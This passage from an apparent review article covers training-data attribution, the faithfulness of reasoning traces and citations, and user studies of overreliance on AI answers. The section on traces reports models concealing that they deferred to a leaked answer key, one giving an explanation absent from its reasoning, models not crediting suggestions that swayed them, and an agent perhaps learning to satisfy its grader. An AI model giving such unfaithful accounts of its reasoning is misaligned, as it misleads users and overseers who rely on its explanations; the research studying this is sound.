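| VGG13 | −0.07 | −0.51 | 0.77 |
| ResNet-20 | −0.06 | 0.09 | 0.76 |

With 20 removals, a correlation between about −0.44 and 0.44 could easily be due to chance, so the first column provides no evidence that the estimates predict the results of ordinary retraining. Noise in retraining may partly explain these weak correlations, but not why the same estimates do much better in the last column.

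Bae and colleagues reasonably argue that the nudged model is good enough for tasks such as finding mislabelled examples. It is less useful for someone asking where an answer came from, because that question is about what the model would have learned without the document. Grosse and colleagues also used the nudged model as their target, so the same caution applies to their results.

### Errors in trajectory methods

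Trajectory methods follow the training run, which should avoid some of these problems. But most assume that each step simply moves the weights against the gradient. Developers, however, usually train language models with AdamW, which also keeps running averages of past gradients and adjusts the step size for each weight.

Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, measured how much this matters. They removed an example from one training step, replayed the rest of the run and compared the actual change in loss with the estimates. Here are the rank correlations for the highest and lowest learning rates they tried on three of their four models:

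| Model | Learning rate | Estimate that ignores AdamW | Estimate that accounts for AdamW |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small image classifier | 0.001 | 0.08 | 0.21 |
| Small image classifier | 0.00001 | 0.72 | 0.79 |
| GPT-2 | 0.0001 | 0.37 | 0.73 |
| GPT-2 | 0.00001 | 0.48 | 0.84 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.000006 | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.0000005 | 0.33 | 0.67 |

Accounting for AdamW helped in every case, but large errors remained at high learning rates. The methods use a linear approximation of a small change's effect, which becomes less accurate as the training steps get larger. The errors also accumulate over later steps, so documents the model processed early in training are the hardest to score. This makes it harder to trace facts learned in a long pretraining run. The test is also easier than the one a user would care about, because it removes an example from a single step rather than from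 all of training.

### Deleting, upweighting and rewriting

In *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested whether developers can use influential examples to control a model's behaviour. They used EK-FAC to rank fine-tuning examples by their influence on *abstention*, or declining to answer a question that has no reliable answer. They then changed 2.5% of the data, choosing examples from the top or bottom of the ranking, and fine-tuned four models with 1 to 7 billion weights.

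Deleting examples or doubling their weight had weak and inconsistent effects, sometimes in the opposite direction to the prediction. Trying other weights didn't help. Rewriting the responses while keeping the instructions worked much better. This table shows how often each model abstained on unanswerable questions after the researchers replaced the chosen responses with abstentions:

| Model | No change | Random examples | Top-ranked examples | Bottom-ranked examples |
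|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo2-1B | 35.4% | 38.5% | 43.0% | 49.0% |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 47.5% | 47.6% | 56.1% | 63.2% |
| Gemma3-4B | 42.0% | 47.5% | 62.8% | 49.3% |
| OLMo2-7B | 46.9% | 50.2% | 59.7% | 63.3% |

Rewriting the examples ranked most influential had a larger effect than rewriting random ones in all four models, so the ranking contains useful information. The models also became somewhat more likely to abstain when they should have answered.

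However, the experiment doesn't show that the original responses caused the original behaviour. In three of the four models, rewriting the bottom-ranked examples, which were supposed to discourage abstention, had the larger effect. Rewriting an example can have a large effect even if deleting it would change little, but a user who sees the example on a list of influences would probably assume that deleting it would matter.

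### Is usefulness a better standard?

*Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) argues that researchers should judge attribution by whether it improves decisions about training data. A ranking of documents is mainly useful for the model it describes, but a general property of helpful or harmful documents could guide the choice of data for later models, and researchers could test it on new data.

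Coalson and others studied toxic language in a model with 160 million weights. Removing the most influential 10% of documents reduced toxicity by at most 10%. Removing half reduced it by 33% but made the model noticeably worse at predicting text. The ranking of documents was therefore a poor guide to what to delete. When the researchers looked at individual tokens, they found that common function words and stray tokens in harmless documents had distorted the document scores. This led them to penalize about 2% of tokens during pretraining, which reduced toxicity by a factor of 4 to 10 in models with up to a billion weights.

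Matlin and colleagues also separate five questions that need different evidence:

| Question | Evidence | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Which data contributed? | Attribution scores with a clearly defined target | Whether the same data would help in future |
| What explains the contribution? | Inspection of the documents and rival explanations | Whether the model depended on that property |
| Does the pattern predict new cases? | Predictions tested on separate evidence | Whether changing the data would have the predicted effect |
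| Does changing the data help? | A controlled comparison that includes side effects | Whether the explanation behind the change was right |
| How does the data shape the model's computation? | A separately tested account of the model's internals | Which data to choose next |

They require criteria derived from attribution to beat less computationally demanding ways of choosing data when tested on new documents, with the same total computing budget, including the computation used to find the criteria. They report no experiments of their own, and the existing evidence is mixed. *DATE-LM* (2025) found that all the attribution methods it tested beat random selection of pretraining data, but a poor choice of one setting could make them worse than random. In the test with risky financial advice, a language model that only read the examples did much better than EK-FAC.

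Developers need to decide what to train on, so they can sensibly judge an attribution method by its usefulness. Users still need a causal test, because a method could improve the next model without correctly explaining any particular answer from the current one.

### What can a user conclude from a list of documents?

Researchers can now compute influence scores for much larger models than they can practically retrain repeatedly. *LoRIF* (Li, Le and colleagues, 2026) scored 3.8 million fine-tuning examples for Apertus-70B, a 70-billion-weight model. It evaluated those scores with the tail-patch test, on which its method did up to 2.2 times as well as an earlier one. For the LDS, which requires retraining, it used the smallest GPT-2 model.

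Direct evidence that scores predict the effect of removing an example therefore comes mainly from language models with up to about a billion weights. Most of this evidence also concerns fine-tuning, although models learn most of their general knowledge in pretraining. The experiments that removed or reweighted training examples for models with 7 billion weights had discouraging results. Users have little reason to assume that the methods work on larger models, although the evidence doesn't prove that they fail.

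Suppose a large model answers "3,475 km" and a tool based on influence functions lists ten influential pages. The list means that, by the tool's estimate, giving these pages slightly more weight in training would make the answer more likely. It doesn't show that the model learned the figure from them or would have answered differently without them. Small differences in rank mean little, especially if another training run could reorder the list.

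The list can still be a useful lead, particularly when the answer is wrong. If the model had answered "3,745 km" and one of the pages contained the same mistake, the match would make that page a much more likely source than its score alone could, because few other documents are likely to contain that error. The developer could then check for other copies of the error, remove them all and retrain a smaller model to see whether the mistake disappears.

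## Can the three layers disagree about the same answer?

Someone who asks about the Moon's diameter could get a justification that doubles its radius, a link to a NASA fact sheet and a list of influential training pages about Mars. All three could be accurate. Researchers have compared these layers in pairs and often found mismatches. Some mismatches reveal a fault in the system, while others occur because the layers give different kinds of information about the answer.

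### Reasoning traces and final answers

Young (2026), in *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, returned to the 12 open models and 498 questions of *Lie to Me*. This time the subject was 10,506 cases in which a model chose the wrong option that a hint had pointed to. Young searched the trace and the final answer separately for words connected with the hint, such as "professor" or "unauthorized":

| Where the words appeared | Cases | Share |
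|---|---|---|
| Trace and answer | 3,402 | 32.4% |
| Trace only | 5,820 | 55.4% |
| Answer only | 48 | 0.5% |
| Neither | 1,236 | 11.8% |

Someone reading only the answers would have found these words in 33% of cases, compared with 88% for someone reading only the traces.

The share of trace-only cases ranged from 19.6% for Qwen3.5-27B to 94.7% for Step-3.5-Flash. It was 72.2% when the hint was a statement that the model had chosen the option before, and 38.7% when the hint was a professor's opinion.

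Many of the omissions were in answers that consisted of a single letter. On an anatomy question, Step-3.5-Flash worked out that A was correct, noted that the leaked answer key had C, and replied "C". This reply hid the reason for the answer but didn't give a false one. DeepSeek-R1's response to a question about diabetes and urinary catheters was more misleading. Its trace contained a medical argument for option B, but it answered D and gave an explanation about diluted urine that appeared nowhere in the trace. A user who saw only the answer would have had no reason to doubt that explanation.

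The 55.4% figure is rough. A model that replies with one letter can't mention anything, so the figure partly measures how short the answers were. The search words also included "source", "pattern" and "consistent", which are common in ordinary reasoning, and long traces are more likely to contain them by chance. But chance matches can't explain cases like the anatomy question, where the model openly defers to the answer key in its trace.

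In *Did the Model Use That?*, Zhou, Sang and colleagues (2026) also checked for the opposite error, in which a model credits information that made no difference. They gave models a question along with a user's suggested answer, and told them to finish with a line naming any information they had relied on. Then they removed the suggestion and asked the question four more times. They counted the suggestion as influential if the model had adopted it but gave that answer in at most one of the four repeats.

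Nine of 11 frontier models credited suggestions that had influenced their answers only 1% to 31% of the time. GPT-5.5 did so 55% of the time, but it also credited 23% of the suggestions that had made no difference.

The researchers then trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, to acknowledge influential suggestions in its trace. They scored the trace and the final line by the same measure:

balanced accuracy = (share of influential suggestions credited + share of other suggestions not credited) ÷ 2

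Always crediting the user, never crediting the user and guessing at random all score 0.50. The trained model's traces scored 0.74, but its final lines scored 0.50 because they never credited an influential suggestion. A developer who checked only the traces would have thought the training had worked, even though users saw no benefit.

Training the final line directly raised its score from 0.49, which is no better than chance, to 0.86. The traces often contained a draft of the final line, and after the training the final line contradicted the draft in 26% of those cases, up from 2%. Agreement between a trace and an answer is therefore weak evidence that either is faithful, since the two nearly always matched when the final lines were no better than chance.

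### Traces, searches and evidence

A search agent is a model that alternates between writing thoughts, sending search queries and reading the results until it answers. Zhichao Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Correctness*, checked three links in this chain:

1. Does each query follow from the thought before it?
2. Does the thought after each set of results make proper use of them?
3. Does the last thought contain the final answer?

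A Claude model judged the first two, and a program checked the third by matching text. Here are the results for three agents of similar size on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from more than one page:

| Agent | Correct answers | Queries that follow from the trace | Thoughts that fit the results | Answers found in the last thought |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search-R1 | 43.3% | 81.7% | 56.4% | 77.4% |
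| ReSearch | 40.6% | 80.8% | 58.6% | 91.2% |
| DeSA | 42.4% | 25.6% | 16.0% | 48.5% |

The three agents were about equally accurate, but how well their traces matched their searches and evidence varied widely. For all three, the weakest match was between the search results and the next thought. The paper concludes that every agent's queries matched its thoughts well, but DeSA's 25.6% contradicts this.

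A version of Search-R1 with an extra reward for correct formatting was an even more extreme case. It answered 48.8% of the questions in Natural Questions correctly, but its last thought contained the answer only 3.2% of the time. It tended to keep writing that it needed to find something out until it ran out of searches and had to answer. A reader of such a trace would think the agent had found nothing.

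These checks compare one text with another, so they can't show what caused the answer. A thought that accurately summarizes a page will pass even if the model answered from memory. A failed check can also be harmless, since the agent may have used a page without writing anything about it.

The VERITAS training method gives an agent a small added reward for thoughts that fit the search results. Across seven question sets, this raised the average share of such thoughts from 60.8% to 69.7%, and the share of correct answers from 43.1% to 44.7%. But the same automatic judge gave the rewards during training and graded the finished agent, so the agent may partly have learned to write what that judge accepts.

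A trace can also disagree with the citations. Khan and Bhuyan, who tested the citations of Search-R1 and ReSearch by planting words, point out that an agent can describe its search accurately and still cite the wrong passage, or reason badly and cite the right one. Neither their study nor the VERITAS study scored traces and citations on the same answers, so nobody knows how often this happens.

Occasionally a conflict is visible in the answer itself. When Abbas and colleagues put false numbers into retrieved passages, 140 of Qwen2.5-14B's answers, about a quarter of the total, included both the false number and the one it had learned in training, with a warning that the source seemed wrong. Smaller models almost never did this. Such an answer is more useful than either number alone because the reader can see that there is something to check.

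### Documents that state a fact and documents that teach it

The natural place to look for a fact's origin is a training document that states it. In *Towards Tracing Factual Knowledge in Language Models Back to the Training Data*, Akyürek, Bolukbasi and colleagues (2022) built a test for this task, which they called *fact tracing*. They found facts that a model got wrong, fine-tuned it on Wikipedia sentences that stated them, and kept the questions that it then answered correctly. For each of these questions, an attribution method should rank the sentences that state the fact above others.

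They measured this with the *mean reciprocal rank*, the average of 1 divided by the position of the first correct sentence. A method that always puts a correct sentence first scores 1, and one whose first correct sentence is always second scores 0.5. BM25, the word-matching formula, scored 0.78. The best result for TracIn, which compares gradients, was 0.62, even though the researchers made its task easier by giving it a short list that always included the correct sentences.

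Word matching again benefits from names that the question and the sentence share. The model may also have partly learned some of the facts before fine-tuning. The researchers therefore repeated the test with invented facts and varied the wording, so that one entity might appear as "entity-4" or "IV-entity". TracIn then scored 1.00 and BM25 0.88.

A model can also learn a fact from a document that doesn't state it. In the researchers' example, a model could learn that Barack Obama was born in Hawaii from a sentence that gives his birthplace as Honolulu.

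Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, separated the two properties. They trained a model with 8 billion weights on 365 million web passages, then searched all of them for the origins of 5,415 facts. They compared two methods that look only at the text, BM25 and a text-similarity model called Gecko, with their own gradient method, TrackStar. For each method's top ten passages, they checked whether any passage stated the fact. They also ran a tail-patch test, measuring how much more likely the correct answer became after one further training step on each passage:

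| Method | Facts with a passage stating them in the top ten | Average rise in the answer's probability |
|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 84.5% | 0.83% |
| Gecko | 82.6% | 0.54% |
| TrackStar | 51.5% | 2.11% |

The text-based methods were much better at finding passages that a reader could use as evidence, while TrackStar's passages had a much larger effect on the model.

Many of TrackStar's passages seem to have helped the model learn what kind of answer to give. For the fact that the Munich Symphony Orchestra comes from Germany, the top passage was a listing for a recording by the Amsterdam Baroque Orchestra. The model also correctly answered that a man called Alemayehu Shumye died in Addis Ababa. The top passage there was about a professor with the first name Alemayehu, so the model may have guessed the city from the name. Other passages were irrelevant. For the city where Cadillac was founded,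 the top passage was a description of a podcast about comics and 1990s nostalgia.

In the 1,592 cases where the model's answer didn't match the reference answer, only 7.1% of the top passages stated the model's answer. Many of those answers were still correct, such as "actor" for Ricky Gervais, where the reference answer was "comedian". Someone looking for the source of a model's error may therefore find no page that states it, because the model guessed from partial information.

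The experiment probably underestimates how much the passages that state a fact contributed, because if the model learned the fact from a page early in training, training the finished model on that page again has little effect. The measure also favours TrackStar because TrackStar uses gradients, which describe the effect of a small training step.

Yu and colleagues, who traced invented facts in Qwen3.5-4B, found the same problem inside the attribution scores. For a token to which the model gives probability p, the usual gradient is

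usual gradient = (1 − p) × gradient of the log-odds

The usual gradient used in training-data tracing gives a token less weight the better the model already predicts it. Suppose a training page contains "3,475", the Moon's diameter in kilometres, and the model predicts that token with 99% probability. The gradient multiplies the token's contribution by 0.01. A word that the model predicts with 20% probability gets a multiplier of 0.8, which is 80 times as large, even if the word has nothing to do with the Moon.

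Using the log-odds gradient removes this multiplier. In one example, it moved a document that taught the relevant rule from 1,499th place out of 1,500 to 12th. Yu and colleagues also tested the change on Akyürek and colleagues' Wikipedia facts by removing the top-ranked documents and retraining. Removing the documents TRAK ranked highest lowered accuracy by 8% with the original gradient and by 40% with the log-odds gradient. Because this test measures the effect of removing documents, the larger drop shows that the change helped TRAK find documents that affected the model's accuracy, not just documents with matching text.

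The gap between influential documents and documents that state the fact is therefore partly caused by flaws in the tracing methods. Some of the gap is probably real, since a model can combine general patterns into an answer that it did not learn from any single document. Chang and colleagues also found that the gap narrowed as models grew and trained on more text.

### Recalled facts and worked calculations

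The gap also depends on the question. *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Ruis, Mozes and colleagues, 2024) used influence functions to rank 5 million training documents for two Cohere models, with 7 billion and 35 billion weights. Each model answered 40 factual questions and 40 simple maths problems, writing out its steps for the maths problems.

For the factual questions, the answer appeared in the 500 most influential documents 55% of the time for the smaller model and 30% for the larger one. The larger model's questions were more obscure, such as what year the Beinecke Library opened. For the maths problems, the researchers found the answer only twice for the smaller model, both times spread over several documents, and never for the larger one.

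For 13 of the 20 arithmetic problems, the researchers found documents in the data containing the result of at least one step, but those documents weren't among the 500 most influential. The influential documents often showed how to do the calculation. For problems about the slope of a line, they included a JavaScript function that calculates a slope from two points. A document that was influential for one slope problem tended to be influential for others with different numbers.

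Ruis and colleagues searched only a sample of the training data, so they may have missed rare documents that mattered more. They think this is unlikely to explain the result, because the documents they did find were clearly relevant.

If a model really calculates the Moon's diameter by doubling its radius, the most influential training documents might be about circles, not the Moon. A user who expected them to state a diameter of 3,475 km would see a conflict with the trace, but documents about circles would fit it quite well.

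### What does a disagreement about the Moon mean?

Suppose a system with web search answers that the Moon is 3,475 km in diameter and cites a page. The table shows what may have happened, depending on whether the page supports the answer, whether the answer depended on the page, and whether the training data states the same figure. In two rows, the system gives a different answer, as noted there.

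| Page supports the answer? | Answer depended on the page? | Training data states the figure? | What may have happened | Error from reading one layer alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | The model had seen the figure in training but needed the page to give it | Training data: thinking that the model answered from memory |
| Yes | Yes | No | The model took the figure from the page | Training data: thinking that the model invented it |
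| Yes | No | Yes | The model answered from memory and cited a matching page | Citation: expecting the answer to change if the page does |
| Yes | No | No | The model converted a figure it had learned in miles, then cited a matching page | Training data: mistaking a correct conversion for an invention |
| No | Yes | Yes or no | The model misread the page and answered "3,475 miles" | Source use: trusting the answer because it came from a good page |
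| No | No | Yes | The model answered from memory and cited the wrong page | Citation: rejecting a correct answer |
| No | No | No | The model guessed "3,745 km" | Justification: believing a neat calculation written to fit the guess |

In any of these rows, the system could add the written justification "I took this from the cited page." That would be true in the first two rows and false in the third, even though the page supports the answer in all three. A user can't tell which row applies by opening the page.

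If both layers could be right, a disagreement between them doesn't necessarily signal a fault. The page can support the answer even if the training data never stated the figure, so the second and fourth rows involve no fault. It is also not a fault if an influential document doesn't mention the Moon, because a document can influence an answer without supporting it.

Other disagreements can't be explained this way. If a trace attributes the answer to a leaked answer key and the final explanation attributes it to medical evidence, at least one of them is wrong about the cause. If a page is cited for the Moon's diameter but doesn't give it, the citation is wrong. The third row is a borderline case. The link is fine if the product offers it as a way to check the answer, but misleading if the product presents it as the answer's source.

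Some disagreements are measurement errors. An attribution method may have missed the right document, as in Yu and colleagues' example, or an automatic judge may have misread a page. A developer should rule out such errors before trying to fix the model.

Agreement among the layers doesn't prove that an answer is correct. The cited page, the training data and the trace could all give 3,745 km because of the same copied typing error.

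### Has anyone compared all three layers?

As of December 2026, no study seems to have measured written justifications, citations and training-data attribution on the same answers. The theoretical framework by Worledge and colleagues comes closest, but it covers only citations and training data.

The results for pairs of layers can't fill this gap. Young's models answered multiple-choice questions without searching, the VERITAS researchers tested small search agents, and Chang and colleagues used a model that had never been trained as an assistant. Multiplying their rates would not give the share of answers on which all three layers disagree, partly because the failures may be related. For example, when a model can answer a question from memory, an unnecessary trace and an unused citation may both be more likely.

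A direct comparison would need a model with a readable trace, a log of the pages it retrieved and complete training data. Ai2's Olmo 3 models already provide the trace and the data. Researchers could give one a search tool, then, for each answer, edit the trace, remove the cited page and rank the training documents. The ranking would be the hardest result to trust, because retraining the model to check it would be too expensive.

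## Do these layers help users judge answers?

Even an accurate justification, citation or list of training documents helps someone judge an answer only if that person looks at it and draws the right conclusion. Researchers test this by giving people answers with and without one of these layers and recording what they do.

### Why ratings of trust are not enough

A layer can raise users' ratings of trust or satisfaction as much for wrong answers as for right ones, so these ratings, though easier to collect, can't by themselves show whether the layer helps users judge answers. In an experiment reported in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025), participants rated how well each response justified its answer, on a scale from 1 to 7. Adding an explanation raised the average rating from 2.58 to 5.52 for right answers and from 2.81 to 5.51 for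 wrong ones.

A better measure looks at what people decide:

acceptance of right answers = right answers that users accept ÷ all right answers shown

acceptance of wrong answers = wrong answers that users accept ÷ all wrong answers shown

The second rate measures overreliance. Appropriate reliance means a high first rate and a low second one. Looking at only one of them can mislead, because a frightening disclaimer could lower the second rate by making people reject every answer, and a persuasive explanation could raise the first by making them accept every answer, without helping anyone tell right answers from wrong ones.

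To calculate these rates, researchers need to know which answers are wrong, so they often plant the errors themselves. *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment in which 77 people did three tasks with a chatbot that gave them plausible misinformation. The researchers measured how much of the misinformation ended up in people's final answers. Those who relied on the chatbot least tended to read the task carefully at the start and to work more independently once they had checked its response, while those who relied on it most kept going back to the response.

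### Do bad citations raise trust too?

Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025), in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, had 303 people each ask ChatGPT ten questions of their own choosing. A website showed them the first few sentences of each reply with zero, one or five numbered citations. The citations were either valid, meaning they were the top Google results for the text of the reply, or random, meaning they came from other participants' questions. The search took place after ChatGPT had answered, so even the valid citations were not its sources.

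Ding and colleagues asked people to rate their trust in each answer from 1 to 10. They report that even random citations raised trust, though less than valid ones did. Five citations raised trust no more than one did.

Participants could check a citation by moving the mouse over its number to see the web address. They did this for 193 of the 1,976 answers with citations, or 9.8%, and they trusted those answers less. When they checked random citations, their average rating was 7.55, which was not significantly different from the 7.73 for answers without citations. A bad citation may therefore raise trust mainly when nobody checks it. But participants may have checked the answers they already doubted, which is how Ding and colleagues interpret the lower ratings. Ding and colleagues also did not record whether the answers were right, so the experiment can't show whether the extra trust was a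 mistake.

Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Search Arena*, found a similar pattern in what people prefer. They ran a website where users asked a question, saw answers from two unnamed AI search systems and could vote for the better one. From more than 12,000 votes, they estimated how each feature of an answer was related to winning. A positive coefficient means that answers with more of the feature tended to win:

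| Feature of the answer | Coefficient |
|---|---|
| Number of citations | 0.21 |
| Claims that the cited page supports | 0.29 |
| Claims for which the cited page is irrelevant | 0.27 |
| Claims that the cited page contradicts | No significant effect |

The last three rows come from a sample of about 800 conversations, in which a language model compared the claims with the pages. Irrelevant citations correlated with winning almost as strongly as supporting ones did. This doesn't show that citations caused the wins, since answers with many citations may have been better in other ways. Most of the questions had no single right answer, since only 19.3% were requests to look up a fact.

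The review *The Rise of AI Search* (2026) describes a large experiment in which links increased trust in AI search results even when the links were incorrect or made up. Citations fail often enough for this to matter. Xu and colleagues found that the cited pages did not support 11.0% of the claims in Google's AI Overviews.

### Explanations, sources and people's decisions

Kim and colleagues began with a small study in which 16 people used ChatGPT to answer three questions each while thinking aloud. ChatGPT's first reply was right in 34 cases, and participants ended up agreeing with it in 33. It was wrong in 13 cases, and they ended up agreeing with it in nine.

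The main experiment had 308 participants in the United States. Each answered eight factual questions with two possible answers, such as "Do more than two thirds of South America's population live in Brazil?" A fictional AI system called Theta helped them, and half of its answers were wrong. Half of the answers included an explanation of about a paragraph and half included three links, with each participant seeing every combination of accuracy, explanation and links once. Participants could open the links but not search the web, and they did not find out whether they had answered correctly.

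In this table, accepting an answer means giving the same final answer as Theta:

| What came with Theta's answer | Accepted when right | Accepted when wrong | Participants' final answers that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | 44.5% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 47.7% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 52.6% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | 51.5% |

Explanations made people more likely to accept Theta's answer whether it was right or wrong. The increase for wrong answers was small enough that it could be due to chance, but earlier experiments found the same effect. Showing sources without an explanation was the only addition that clearly led people to accept more right answers and fewer wrong ones. Adding an explanation to the sources undid most of their benefit when Theta was wrong.

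This doesn't mean that developers should always leave out the explanation. The share of users' final answers that are right depends on how often the system is right, p:

right final answers = p × (acceptance of right answers) + (1 − p) × (1 − acceptance of wrong answers)

Theta was right half the time. If a system were right 90% of the time and people behaved in the same way, they would be right 69.2% of the time with sources alone and 74.2% with sources and an explanation. Under the same assumption, adding the explanation improves people's accuracy when the system is right more than about 57% of the time. But someone who accepted every answer from the 90% system would be right 90% of the time, so people's overall accuracy can be high without any judgment on their part and can't replace the two separate rates. People would probably also accept more answers in every condition if they knew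 that the system was usually right.

Kim and colleagues chose unusually hard questions that fewer than half of the people in a pilot study had answered correctly. The wrong answers therefore often looked more plausible than the right ones, which is probably why people who saw only the answer accepted more wrong answers than right ones. Participants might have found the explanations easier to judge on subjects they knew better.

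The sources were also unusually good. All the links led to real, relevant pages, and most of the information on them was accurate, even when Theta's answer was wrong. Participants who opened a link therefore had a good chance of finding the right answer. Users are less likely to find it when a source contains the same error as the answer.

#### Contradictions

Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. One said that more than two thirds of South America's population live in Brazil, but gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, a share of roughly half. Participants accepted wrong answers 69.7% of the time when the explanation contradicted itself and 83.3% of the time when it was consistent.

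ChatGPT happened to produce the contradictions when it wrote the explanations, and they affected only three questions, so differences between the questions could explain part of the gap. But 19 participants wrote that they had disagreed with Theta because it contradicted itself. Kim and colleagues suggest using software to find and highlight such contradictions.

#### Who clicked?

Of the 308 participants, 189 never clicked a source, and 45 clicked at least one in all four tasks that had sources. When Theta was wrong, people gave the right answer 37.0% of the time if they had clicked a source and 24.2% if they had not. In tasks without sources, the figure was 19.5%.

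The experiment randomly assigned whether sources were offered, but people chose whether to click on them. The fall in acceptance of wrong answers from 78.2% to 68.2% is therefore good evidence that offering sources helped. The difference between people who clicked and people who didn't is weaker evidence that clicking helped, because people who click may be more careful or may already suspect that something is wrong. Those who clicked still accepted 63% of the wrong answers.

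### How often do people open sources in ordinary use?

Participants in an experiment know they have to judge the answers, which probably makes them check more than usual. In Kim and colleagues' think-aloud study, with a researcher on the call, participants clicked on sources in 63.8% of the cases where sources were provided. In the online experiment, the figure was 25.8%.

The rate in ordinary searches seems to be far lower. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues, 2026) analyzed browsing that 900 US adults agreed to let the Pew Research Center monitor in March 2025. People clicked a source cited in an AI Overview in about 1% of their visits to result pages with an overview. They clicked an ordinary search result in 8% of those visits, compared with 15% of visits to pages without an overview.

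The 1% figure may be slightly too low, because the researchers recorded at most three sources for each overview. They also collected the overviews in April, after the searches, so some people may have seen different ones. Even allowing for both problems, the true figure is probably small.

These figures can't show whether the overviews caused people to click less, because Google shows overviews for particular kinds of search. Agarwal and Sen (2026) tested this with a randomized experiment in *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*. They recruited 1,065 people in the United States to install a browser extension for two weeks. For some of them, the extension removed the overviews and moved the other results up to fill the gap. Over 95% of participants noticed no change or were unsure.

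Overviews reduced clicks to outside websites by about 38%. In searches that would normally show an overview, people averaged 0.38 such clicks per search when they saw it and 0.61 when the extension had removed it. Almost all of the effect came from overviews at the top of the page. The two researchers later reported a similar figure, 39.8%, in a ProMarket article. People with and without overviews still gave similar ratings for how easily they found information and how good the results were.

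The experiment did not measure whether clicking more gave people more accurate beliefs. A search can succeed without a click. *Measuring User Success in Randomized Search Experiments*, a Microsoft paper by Hwang, Agrawal and colleagues (2026), calls this "good abandonment", meaning that the user leaves because the answer was enough. A click can also lead to a page that doesn't help. The 1% figure therefore shows that people rarely check AI Overviews by opening their sources, but it doesn't show how many wrong answers they accept.

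#### Why don't people check?

Checking takes time. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, tasks in which people clicked a source took 2.11 minutes on average, and those in which they didn't took 1.08. It makes sense to spend the extra minute when

chance that the answer is wrong × chance that checking reveals it × harm from the error > cost of checking

An error in the Moon's diameter usually does almost no harm, while an error in a drug dose could do enormous harm. It is therefore often reasonable not to check an answer, but people have to guess how likely an error is and how much harm it would do. A fluent explanation or a list of citations can make an error seem less likely than it is. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) points out that even people with little confidence in a system may accept its answers unchecked, because their time and attention are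 limited.

Users can also ask the system a further question. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026), which examines 489,283 replies to chatbots, warns that asking for confirmation can send users back to the system that made the claim. Kim and colleagues' think-aloud study suggests that this is a real problem. They had participants repeat their tasks with follow-up prompts, such as asking ChatGPT to explain why it might be wrong. Participants gave the same final answer in 44 of 47 cases. Their confidence rose in 19 cases and fell in eight, and one reason they gave for the increase was that ChatGPT had repeated its answer.

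### Can a better design help?

*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) divides the remedies for overreliance into two main groups. Some encourage people to consider the evidence for themselves. Others help them understand the system and how reliable it is, usually by explaining its outputs.

#### Quoted passages

*To Believe or Not To Believe* (Irons, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) directly compared source passages with explanations. A language model had extracted details from three news articles about conservation research, such as where a study took place and what it found. Participants judged whether each detail was correct according to the article, and about 30% of the details were wrong. One group had the full article, a second had the three paragraphs that best matched the detail, and a third had an explanation written by a language model.

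People given the three paragraphs judged about as accurately as people given the full article, and were faster. People given the explanation were also faster, but they accepted more of the details and missed more of the errors. There were early signs that this problem was worse for complex details, and Irons and colleagues suggest that the full article may be better for those.

The model that wrote the explanations was told to justify each detail, whether or not it was right. It sometimes explained why a wrong detail was wrong instead, and the researchers kept those explanations in the test. Asking the model to argue both for and against each detail might have done less harm. But justifications in ordinary question-answering systems also usually defend the answer, so the test was reasonably realistic.

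#### Highlighted evidence

Long web pages take time to search. *PageGuide* (Nguyen, Bui and colleagues, 2026) presents a browser extension that answers questions about web pages and marks the evidence on the page. For example, if a user asks when a recreation centre closes on Friday, clicking the citation scrolls to the timetable and highlights the entry "Fri 21 Rec Center 4-9p".

In a test with 92 people, the highlights raised the accuracy of their judgements from 65% to 77% and cut the average time from 73 to 67 seconds. The tasks included both right and wrong answers, so the combined accuracy figure doesn't show how much of the improvement came from catching errors. The highlights also make checking easier only when they mark the relevant evidence. A highlight on one sentence could distract readers from a correction in the next.

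#### The layout of citations

*Seeing to Think?* (He and Liu, 2026) tested four ways of showing the same sources to 372 people, who used a chatbot to write a short essay on a subject such as universal health care. The sources appeared in a list that users had to open, in a card that popped up under the mouse, at the end of the answer, or in a sidebar that lined up each source with the text citing it. When the chatbot's answers contained many citations, people with the sidebar wrote essays that scored higher for critical thinking and for combining evidence.

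This is encouraging, but an automatic method scored the essays, and the experiment did not measure how many false claims people accepted. Participants also had to watch a video about the layout and cite at least four sources, whereas people who only want a quick answer may ignore a sidebar, just as they ignore links. The layout may matter less for trust. In a study by Do and others, described in the survey *Attribution, Citation, and Quotation* (2025), citations made answers seem more trustworthy, but whether they appeared as links in the text or as highlighting made no significant difference.

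#### Explanations that worked

Explanations don't always increase overreliance. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) reports an experiment with questions from the LSAT, the admission test for US law schools. An AI model that was right 60% of the time suggested an answer to each question, with different kinds of support:

| What people saw | Accepted right suggestions | Answered correctly when the suggestion was wrong | Correct answers overall |
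|---|---|---|---|
| Suggestion only | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Suggestion and probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |
| Suggestion and an expert's explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| Suggestion and a language model's explanation | Over 87% | Under 50%, but the highest of the four | 72.5% |

The "over 87%" figure follows from the other numbers. If people overcame fewer than half of the wrong suggestions, they could reach 72.5% overall only by accepting more than 87.5% of the right ones.

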